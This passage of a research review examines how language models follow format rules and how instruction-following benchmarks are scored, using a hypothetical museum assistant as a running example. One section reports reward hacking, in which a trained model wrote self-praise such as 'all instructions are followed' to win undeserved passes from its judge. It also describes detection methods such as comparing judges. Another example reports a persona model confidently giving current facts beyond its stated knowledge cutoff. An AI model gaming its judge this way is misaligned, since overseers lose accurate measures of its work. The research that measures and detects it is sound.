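The studies ban different things, which can explain why they disagree. A ban is harder to follow the more the model would otherwise have used the banned item. An essay can easily do without most individual words, and the model might not have used the banned one anyway. A one-word answer leaves no room for a synonym, and a banned letter is hard to avoid because many ordinary words contain it. A question about opening hours is therefore a weaker test of Ada's ban on exclamation marks than a visitor's mention of a child's birthday, which gives her more reason to use one.

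A popular explanation for why models use banned words is that naming a word makes them more likely to use it. To test this, Rana compared the word's probability with and without the ban, counting a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer contained the word. The ban had raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. The model failed on 41% of the prompts where the ban raised the probability and on 22% of the others.

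Bans sometimes backfire, but most failures had another cause. In 40% of failures, the ban clearly lowered the word's probability, but not by enough. In the remaining third, it had little effect. Rana recommends wording such as "Do not mention any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris" but didn't test it, so it is unclear whether naming the banned word causes the backfiring.

For 250 prompts, Rana also replaced the activations in one layer, or stage of the model's computation, at the point of answering with those from the run without the ban. Doing this in the last few layers raised the banned word's probability by up to 0.38 where the ban had worked and lowered it by up to 0.15 where it had failed. This is good causal evidence that the ban affects the answer through the late layers. It comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, so larger models writing longer answers may work differently.

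### A demanding task at the same time

Mittal tested whether models follow a format rule less often when they are given extra work. The study used 90 IFEval prompts, each containing a writing task and a format rule, and added a second task such as a trivia question, an arithmetic problem or a news summary. On the original prompts, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B followed the rule 86% to 89% of the time. Adding the second task lowered compliance by 1 to 20 percentage points (2% to 21% according to the abstract).

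Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the reply. DeepSeek's success rate at finishing with a required phrase dropped by 50 points when an arithmetic problem followed, while compliance with bans on words held steady. These figures are rough because each type of rule had only six prompts.

Mittal compares the results to failures of prospective memory, a person's ability to remember to do something later, with the second task interfering with the model's ability to follow the rule. The examples suggest a simpler cause, which is that the checker fails replies that arguably do what the user asked. One prompt asks for a rap song that ends with "Peace!" and nothing after it, followed by a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary, but the checker failed the reply because "Peace!" was not at the very end.

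Mittal read 187 replies that got the second task right but broke the rule. In at least 114 of them, the model followed the rule in only part of the reply. Many of these failures could be disagreements about how much of the reply the rule covered.

This also casts doubt on the study's remedy. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100% with a reminder at the end of the prompt, but that version also put the rule under its own heading and removed the original writing task. With only one task left, it was clearer what the rule covered.

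In a later experiment, adding only the reminder raised the share of replies that followed every rule by an average of 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. In individual conditions, which had ten prompts each, the effect ranged from a 30-point gain to a 30-point drop. The reminder told the model to follow the formatting instructions without repeating them. Repeating the requirements worked much better in the long conversations that Kutomanov describes.

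The later experiment is also a fairer test of extra work, because most of its rules clearly apply to the whole reply. When Mittal added three arithmetic problems to prompts with five rules, the share of replies that followed every rule fell from 55% to 32.5% for o4-mini and from 95% to 75% for Llama, but stayed at 65% for DeepSeek. Extra work probably makes models miss rules, but the size of the effect is uncertain because each figure comes from about 20 replies and solving the problems adds text that can break a word limit.

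### When rules harm the task

Rules can also make a model worse at the task itself. Qi and colleagues showed this by adding rules that a model's own successful answers already met. In another experiment, they required answers to mathematics problems to include between 1 and 16 keywords. Eight models met the keyword requirements 94% of the time on average but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before. Most of the loss came with the first five keywords.

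The smaller models kept about 77% of their successes when given a single rule on length or keywords, compared with 84% or 85% for a rule on method or structure. The difference was largest in coding, where a required or forbidden word can break a program.

Mittal reports that adding a rule lowered o4-mini's accuracy on single arithmetic problems from 93% to 86%. The larger drop Mittal reports, from 93% to 27%, compares one problem without the rule to three problems with it.

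Qi and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention. At each step of an answer, they took the smallest set of tokens that received half of the attention and counted how many belonged to the rules, adjusting for the rules' length. In seven models, the rules received more attention in failed answers to mathematics problems than in successful ones, and the difference grew towards the end of the answer.

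This is only a correlation. Attention to the rules might distract a model from the problem, or a model that has already gone wrong might turn back to the rules. Of the 50 failures the researchers read, some had little to do with reasoning, since the response contained the correct solution but left out a unit or a special case.

This result and the work on persona drift seem to contradict each other, but both are compatible with a trade-off between following rules and doing the task. In the persona drift work, Li and colleagues improved adherence by increasing attention to the system prompt, but their method also lowered accuracy on a knowledge exam.

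The timing of attention may also matter. Vasileva cites *Attend to the Active* (Lv and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers steered a model's attention as it answered, to counter distraction from parts of an instruction that didn't apply at that moment. Performance improved by 6 to 10 points. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the attention directly.

Attention alone can be a misleading explanation for why a model fails. In Rana's study, the model attended more to the banned word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

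### Tension between rules

Rules that don't contradict each other can still be hard to follow together. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) gives the example of writing at least 300 words without repeating any. It argues that such tension helps explain why models follow a smaller share of the rules in long lists.

One study measured conflict between a prompt's rules by giving a model each pair of rules and counting how often it broke at least one. A prompt's conflict score is the sum of these counts divided by the number of rules. The average score rose from 0.24 for prompts with two rules to 2.03 for prompts with ten, while the share of rules that Llama 3.3 70B followed fell from 88% to 66%.

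The tension score rises with the number of rules even if the tension between them doesn't, because each rule is paired with one other in a list of two and with nine others in a list of ten. Dividing the ten-rule score of 2.03 by nine gives 0.23, almost the same as the two-rule score, so the average pair was no harder in the longer list. A single difficult rule also raises the score of every pair it belongs to. Prompts with higher scores did have lower compliance, but difficult rules could explain that without any tension between rules.

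Some pairs of rules may still conflict. In all three models Mittal tested, joint compliance with a word limit and a set number of bullet points was 15 to 22 points lower than for the average pair. Confirming a conflict requires comparing compliance with the pair to compliance with each rule on its own.

### Position in the prompt

A rule's position in the list seems to matter mainly when the list is very long. In Vasileva's shorter lists, position explained less than 1% of the variation in whether models followed a rule.

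*Order Matters*, a 2025 study by Zeng and colleagues, seems to contradict this. Vasileva cites it as finding that the order of the rules changed performance by up to 25%. She tested whether being first or fifth in the list helps a rule on average, across random orders. That average could miss any benefit from putting difficult rules first and easy ones last.

When Qi and colleagues moved the whole list of rules from after the mathematics problem to before it, the changes in six models' scores ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 3.5. Position matters much more when two instructions conflict, because the model then has to choose between them. Ada's museum can test for an effect by reversing her list of eight rules, though it will probably find little with so few rules.

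### Length of the conversation

In ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues found that models broke rules from early turns no more often than rules from recent turns. Its conversations of four to ten turns were too short to show an effect of length. The same researchers report that accuracy falls as the conversation grows in SEQUOR, a 2026 test by Canaverde and colleagues with conversations of 50 turns.

The most obvious difference between the tests is length, and a decline could begin after the tenth turn. SEQUOR scores every turn, while ComplexIF scores only the final reply and supplies earlier replies written by a strong model. A model in ComplexIF therefore never sees its own earlier mistakes. In an ordinary conversation, a reply that breaks a rule stays in view and may encourage the model to break it again.

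ComplexIF's filter for solvable tasks may also hide some of the effect, since it would have removed any task that the strong model kept failing because the conversation was long.

A test of how conversation length affects models has to keep the number of rules constant. Multi-IF adds a rule at each later turn, so models' scores may fall because of the extra rules rather than the extra turns.

Most of Ada's visitors will probably leave within ten turns, so ComplexIF is the closer match for her format rules. It is less informative about her persona, which can start to fade within those ten turns.

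### Finding the cause of a failure

When Ada breaks a rule, the museum can change one thing, run the question again several times and compare the results.

| Failure seen | Likely causes | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Ada uses a banned word or mark | She would normally use it there, or naming it made it likelier | Remove the ban and count how often the item appears. Then ban it without naming it. |
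| She goes slightly over the word limit | She miscounts, or she ignores the limit | Try limits of 60 and 100 words. If the length of her replies changes with the limit, she is probably miscounting. |
| She follows a rule in only part of the reply | The rule's scope is unclear, or the change of task disrupts it | State that the rule covers the whole reply. If she still breaks it, swap the order of the tasks. |
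| She breaks a rule only on hard questions | The task is demanding, or the reply is longer | Ask an easy question that needs an equally long reply. |
| She gets the answer wrong only when the rules are present | The rules interfere, the prompt is longer, or the grader misses a correct answer | Have a person check the answer. Then replace the rules with a longer wording of the question. |
| She breaks the last rules in a list | Their position, or their difficulty | Reverse the list. |
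| She mishandles a conditional rule | She misjudges the condition, or she can't do what the rule requires | Tell her whether the condition holds. |
| She breaks a rule only when a second rule is present | The two conflict, or any extra rule would have the same effect | Replace the second rule with an unrelated one of similar difficulty. |
| She breaks a rule late in a conversation | The length, the extra rules, or her own earlier mistakes | Correct her earlier replies and repeat the last turn. Then shorten the conversation but keep every rule. |

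## Whether the scores measure one stable capability

The follow-up tests for Ada change a prompt on purpose, but visitors also do this all the time without meaning to. One asks "When are you open on Sunday?" and the next types "sunday hours + prices pls", so a score on one wording helps the museum only if it holds for the others. The museum will probably also use published scores to choose Ada's model, and those scores help only if a good result on one test predicts a good result on another.

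### Ten versions of each prompt

Besides repairing IFEval's faulty prompts, *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* extends the test into IFEval++, which keeps the 541 prompts and adds nine close variants of each. Three variants reword the prompt, three add a compatible requirement that the checker does not test, and three slightly change the requirement or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

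The score is called reliable@k:

reliable@k = share of prompts on which the model passes all k versions

Suppose the museum writes ten questions in four versions each, and two models each pass 36 of the 40 versions. The first model fails all four versions of one question, so its reliable@4 is 90%. The second fails one version of each of four questions, so its reliable@4 is 60%. The museum can find and fix one question that always fails much more easily than four that fail only occasionally.

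The researchers tested 46 models, and every one scored lower on reliable@10 than on the original prompts. The largest relative drop was 61.8%, for Qwen3 0.6B, which went from 58.0% to 22.2%. The smallest was 18.3%, for GPT-5, which went from 95.9% to 78.4%.

Much of that drop comes from failures compounding across the ten versions, as they do with long lists of rules. If its failures were independent, GPT-5 would have passed all ten versions on only 66% of prompts. A fairer comparison is with a model answering the same prompt ten times, with some randomness in its replies.

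| Model | Original prompt, once | Original prompt, all ten attempts | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

The 12 to 18 point gap between the last two columns is a better estimate of how much small changes to the prompt affect scores. Rewording accounts for little of the gap in strong models. Llama 3.3 70B passed the original and all three rewordings on 88.9% of prompts, but on only about 80% when the variants added or changed a requirement. Those variants may be harder, so failing them isn't always a sign of instability.

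The effect also depends on the rule. Across six models, the rule to give the text a title had an average success rate of 99.1% and a reliable@10 of 96.0%. For word limits, the figures were 89.7% and 63.3%. In a pilot with Qwen3 8B, changing "at most 600 words" to "at most 610" made many replies fail.

Rankings can also change: Gemma 3 27B was 17th of the 26 open models on the original prompts but 7th on reliable@10. Giving a model a persona in the system prompt lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%, and a system prompt that urged it to follow instructions didn't help. The museum should therefore run its variants with Ada's real system prompt.

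### Confidence intervals

Even with fixed wording, a pass rate depends on which questions the evaluator happened to choose. For a task pass rate p on n questions, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If Ada answers 132 of 200 questions perfectly, her rate is 66% with a margin of about 6.6 points either way, so the interval is 59% to 73%. On the 75 prompts of ComplexConstraints, a score of 40% has a margin of about 11 points. The formula is inaccurate near 0% or 100%, where the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, is more reliable.

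Suppose a second model answers 120 of the same questions perfectly, or 60%. Its interval overlaps with Ada's, but that doesn't make the two models equal. Because both answered the same questions, the evaluator can ignore those where they had the same result. If 20 questions went only to Ada's model and 8 only to the other, the margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(20 + 8 − (20 − 8)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 5.1 points

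The lead of 6 points is then between 0.9 and 11.1, so it is probably real.

It is tempting to get a narrower interval by counting criteria. If all eight apply to each of the 200 questions, there are 1,600 verdicts, and a requirement pass rate of 95% seems to have a margin of only 1.1 points. But failures tend to cluster in the same replies, so eight verdicts on one reply contain less information than eight verdicts on separate replies. The correction multiplies the margin by

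√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of criteria per reply and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same reply. With ρ at 0.067, the average Vasileva found for pairs of rules, the margin is 1.3 points. With ρ at 0.3 it is 1.9, and with ρ at 1 it is 3.0, the same as for 200 verdicts.

An evaluator who doesn't know ρ can use a bootstrap. The evaluator draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, keeps all the criteria of each, and computes the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores is the interval. Xu and colleagues resample whole tasks this way in their analysis of conversation length.

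Questions can also be related to one another. Xu and colleagues built the 1,471 tasks in the judged half of ComplexIF from 517 seed prompts. Tasks from the same seed may well fail together, and if they do, the evaluator should resample seeds rather than individual tasks. None of these intervals accounts for a change of judge, which alone can move a score by more than the margin.

### Agreement between tests

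ComplexIF tested the same 14 models on a program-checked half and a judged half, so the two kinds of instruction-following can be compared directly. Xu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.92 between the halves, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was best on the program-checked half and Claude Opus 4.6 on the judged half. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came sixth on one and third on the other.

The judged half can catch errors that counting words or searching for phrases would miss, such as one made by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system prompt told it to play Pixel, a social media strategist whose knowledge ended in early 2023, and to admit that limit. When the user asked for the hottest hashtags of June 2024, Gemini kept Pixel's playful tone but confidently supplied "the absolute latest playbook" instead of admitting that limit.

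The correlation of 0.92 comes mostly from the difference between strong and weak models. The same seven models are in the top half of both rankings. The correlation calculated from the published scores is only 0.43 among those seven, compared with 0.90 among the other seven. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but the museum will be choosing among the strong models, where the two sets of scores agree least.

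The test conditions may also have raised the overall figure, because the five proprietary models ran with reasoning on, eight of the nine open models ran with it off, and reasoning probably helps on both halves. However, Claude Opus 4.6's lead on the judged tasks is weak evidence of a special strength, because it wrote and filtered those tasks.

ComplexIF scores had a correlation of 0.82 with scores on IFBench, the program-checked test whose rules ComplexIF reuses, when both tests required every rule to pass under strict checking. The correlation was between 0.93 and 0.96 with IFBench's other scoring methods. Only seven open models have scores on both tests, so the 95% interval around 0.82 runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. Some agreement is also expected because the tests share rules.

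Tests with less in common can disagree sharply. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were only two points apart on IFBench, but Mehta and colleagues list them almost 34 points apart on ComplexConstraints. The margin of 11 points is too small to explain that gap. Either GPT-5.5 gained a skill that IFBench doesn't test, or something about the settings lowered GPT-5.4's score on ComplexConstraints.

### Gains on tests a model never trained on

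Correlations across models can't show why scores rise together, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Training experiments are more informative, because researchers can improve one skill and check whether others improve too.

He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick with reinforcement learning on generated rubrics. A reply earned a reward only if a judge found that it met every criterion. The judge was another copy of the model, which they had trained on experts' verdicts. On AdvancedIF, whose prompts came from the same supplier as the training prompts, the average task pass rate rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. On MultiChallenge, an outside test of whether a model carries instructions and facts through a conversation, the score rose from 37.4% to 40.3%. The IFEval score rose only from 89.9% to 90.0%, but it had little room to improve.

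Mehta and colleagues got larger gains with a much smaller model, Qwen3 4B, and about 900 expert-written tasks. All of these were single messages.

| Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, overall | 28.2% | 36.6% | 8.4 |
| – single messages | 34.1% | 40.1% | 6.0 |
| – requirements from earlier turns | 28.8% | 35.9% | 7.1 |
| – system prompts | 22.5% | 34.9% | 12.4 |
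| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1% | 51.2% | 10.1 |
| – keeping to earlier instructions | 23.6% | 45.7% | 22.1 |
| – remembering details from earlier turns | 59.5% | 65.3% | 5.8 |

The largest gains were on conversations and system prompts, which the training didn't include. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive in one long message or over several turns. This is plausible, and a model that had only memorised the style of its training tasks would be unlikely to improve most on other kinds of task.

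However, the experiment was a single training run, and it did not compare the model with one trained equally long on something else, such as mathematics. Practice at reasoning of any kind might therefore have produced some of the gain. Surge AI's experts also wrote AdvancedIF, so that test is less independent of the training data than MultiChallenge.

Other training has transferred poorly. Pyatkin and colleagues found that some of what models learn from program-checked rules is tied to the exact range of numbers they were trained on. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, training Qwen2.5 7B on further variants of IFEval's prompts raised its reliable@10 from 34.8% to above 45%, while general instruction data slightly lowered it. The researchers removed only exact copies of the test prompts from the training data, so the model was still trained on prompts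 very similar to those in the test.

He and colleagues report a result that would be strong evidence for separate skills, but the table it comes from probably contains an error. When they gave partial credit during training, the score on single messages fell from the untrained model's 60.7% to 49.8%, while the score on earlier-turn requirements rose from 51.0% to 64.4%. Swapping the 49.8% and the 64.4% would bring both into line with the other runs. For another reward in the same table, the three published parts average 52.8%, not the stated 55.7%.

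### Learning to please the judge

A model can also raise its score by learning to exploit flaws in its judge. Early in training, He and colleagues saw replies that included the claim "all instructions are followed", which led the judge to pass them wrongly. They added one criterion against such claims and another against replies that break off mid-sentence, and report that this solved the problem.

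*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with training against programs. Models exploit a program through its explicit rules, as the model that repeated its keywords in bold did. Judges are more vulnerable to flattery, self-praise and length, which are harder to spot in a score.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's apparent progress is of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and scientific rubrics. At regular intervals, they counted the criteria that the training judge had begun to pass but that three stronger judges all rejected.

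| Training judge | Wrong share of new passes, medicine | Wrong share of new passes, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker judge, the model was mostly learning to get passes it didn't deserve. The medical model's score on HealthBench, an outside test, peaked partway through this training and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger judge, the score kept rising.

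About a third of the 53,447 wrong passes went to replies that did only one of the two things a criterion required, which is another reason to split compound criteria, especially in a rubric meant for training. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many wrong passes, but the types of error occurred in almost the same proportions, so judges seem to share weaknesses.

A better judge can't fix a rubric that omits something important. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that even after a model was trained with the stronger judge, judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Their rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, so a rubric with a word limit, like Ada's, might do less harm.

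*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect the problem. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same replies to unfamiliar questions. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is learning the training judge's habits. A constant difference in strictness between the judges can't produce that pattern. The method fails, though, if the model fools both judges. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which training with a reasoning judge led to replies that also fooled the stronger reference judge.

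This affects how to interpret the gains of 8.4 and 10.1 points. Mehta and colleagues trained with GPT-5 mini as the judge, while o3-mini graded AdvancedIF, so quirks specific to GPT-5 mini can't explain the gain on that test. Both gains could still partly reflect habits that language-model judges in general score highly, because a language model also graded MultiChallenge. Mehta and colleagues looked for padding and empty claims in a sample of replies and found no systematic decline in quality. A program-checked test such as IFBench would have given stronger evidence, because its scores don't depend on a language model's judgment.

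### From chat to agent work

An AI agent uses tools and takes several steps to complete a task, often under long instructions. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) paired the system prompts of 50 real agents, including the coding tool Cursor, with user requests. The resulting 707 instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 requirements. The paper tested models from 2025 or earlier.

No model met every requirement on more than 27.2% of the instructions. GPT-4o met 58.5% of the individual requirements but scored 87.0% on IFEval. Rules that apply only under a condition and rules on using tools were the hardest, and the better models met 35% to 46% of them. When instructions exceeded 6,000 words, task pass rates were close to zero.

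To find out why models failed to follow conditional rules, Qi and colleagues removed the condition from each failed rule and told the model that the rule always applied. In more than 30% of cases the model then followed the rule, which suggests that it had misjudged the condition. In the remaining cases, the model had trouble with the rule itself. A test without conditions would miss errors in judging them, so it would cover only part of what agents need.

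The drop from 87.0% to 58.5% shows that the agent instructions are harder, but it doesn't show whether chat tests predict which model will follow them best. AgentIF provides little evidence on that because the five best models scored so closely, passing between 24.9% and 27.2% of the instructions. The 707 instructions also share 50 system prompts, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be if they were independent. Two small models that researchers had trained specifically to follow instructions showed no visible advantage over Mistral 7B, a general model of the same size. They met 47.2% and 44.3% of the requirements, and Mistral 7B met 46.8%.

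Despite its name, AgentIF grades single replies. OctoBench grades whole coding sessions, where models passed most checks but rarely passed every check in a task. In CoreCraft, a simulated company where agents handle customer support, the best result Mehta and colleagues list is 30.8%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Only two models appear on both the CoreCraft and ComplexConstraints lists. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat DeepSeek v3.2 by 40.4% to 1.8% on ComplexConstraints, which tests chat, but by only 27.2% to 24.1% on CoreCraft. The comparison is rough because only the CoreCraft entry specifies DeepSeek's reasoning version, but it is a reason not to infer agent rankings from chat scores.

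Agents also fail for reasons that have little to do with following rules. One searched for "Vortex Labs", got no results because the database had "VortexLabs", and gave up. A low score on CoreCraft may therefore come from poor searching, even if the model would have obeyed every policy it found.

Training on some agent tasks can improve performance on others. After training on CoreCraft's rubrics, GLM 4.6 improved by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests of tool use. It also became more consistent on one of them, Toolathlon, where the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose from 9.3% to 17.6%. Nobody has yet shown the same for a model trained only on chat instructions.

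### One ability or several

These results have two possible explanations, which make different predictions. Models may have a general ability to keep track of requirements and check an answer against them, which each test measures with some noise. Or instruction-following may be several separate skills, such as counting words, holding a persona and recognising when a condition applies. Scores on these skills would still rise together, because developers usually increase a model's size, data and reasoning at the same time.

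| Comparison | One general ability | Several skills that rise together |
|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of rule are hard | the same kinds for every model | different kinds for different models |
| Two models of similar strength | keep the same order on most tests | swap places depending on the test |
| Training on one kind of requirement | helps with all kinds | helps mainly with similar kinds |
| A good chat score | predicts rule-following by agents | predicts it only for the kinds of rule both involve |

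The same kinds of rules tend to be hard for different models, which suggests a general ability. Xu and colleagues sorted IFBench's rules into seven families and ranked the families by difficulty for each model. For a typical pair of models, the correlation between the rankings was 0.86. There were exceptions, such as format rules, where Gemini 3.1 Pro met 73.2% and GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B only about 32%. The shared order of difficulty could also arise because some skills are harder for any model to learn.

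Transfer from single messages to conversations is also evidence for a general ability, though the shared skill may be narrower, such as keeping track of a long list. The swaps among strong models are evidence against a general ability, as is the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which appears on one test but not the other. A museum choosing among the best models would be safer assuming that there are several skills and testing each kind of rule that Ada needs.

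A better experiment could separate the readings. Researchers would train one copy of a model on judged rubrics and another on mathematics for the same length of time, then give both copies a program-checked test, a judged test and an agent test with explicit policies. If the rubric-trained copy did better on all three, that would be good evidence for a general ability to follow instructions. If it did better only on the judged test, it might have learned either a narrower skill or what judges prefer, and people would have to grade a sample of its replies to tell which.
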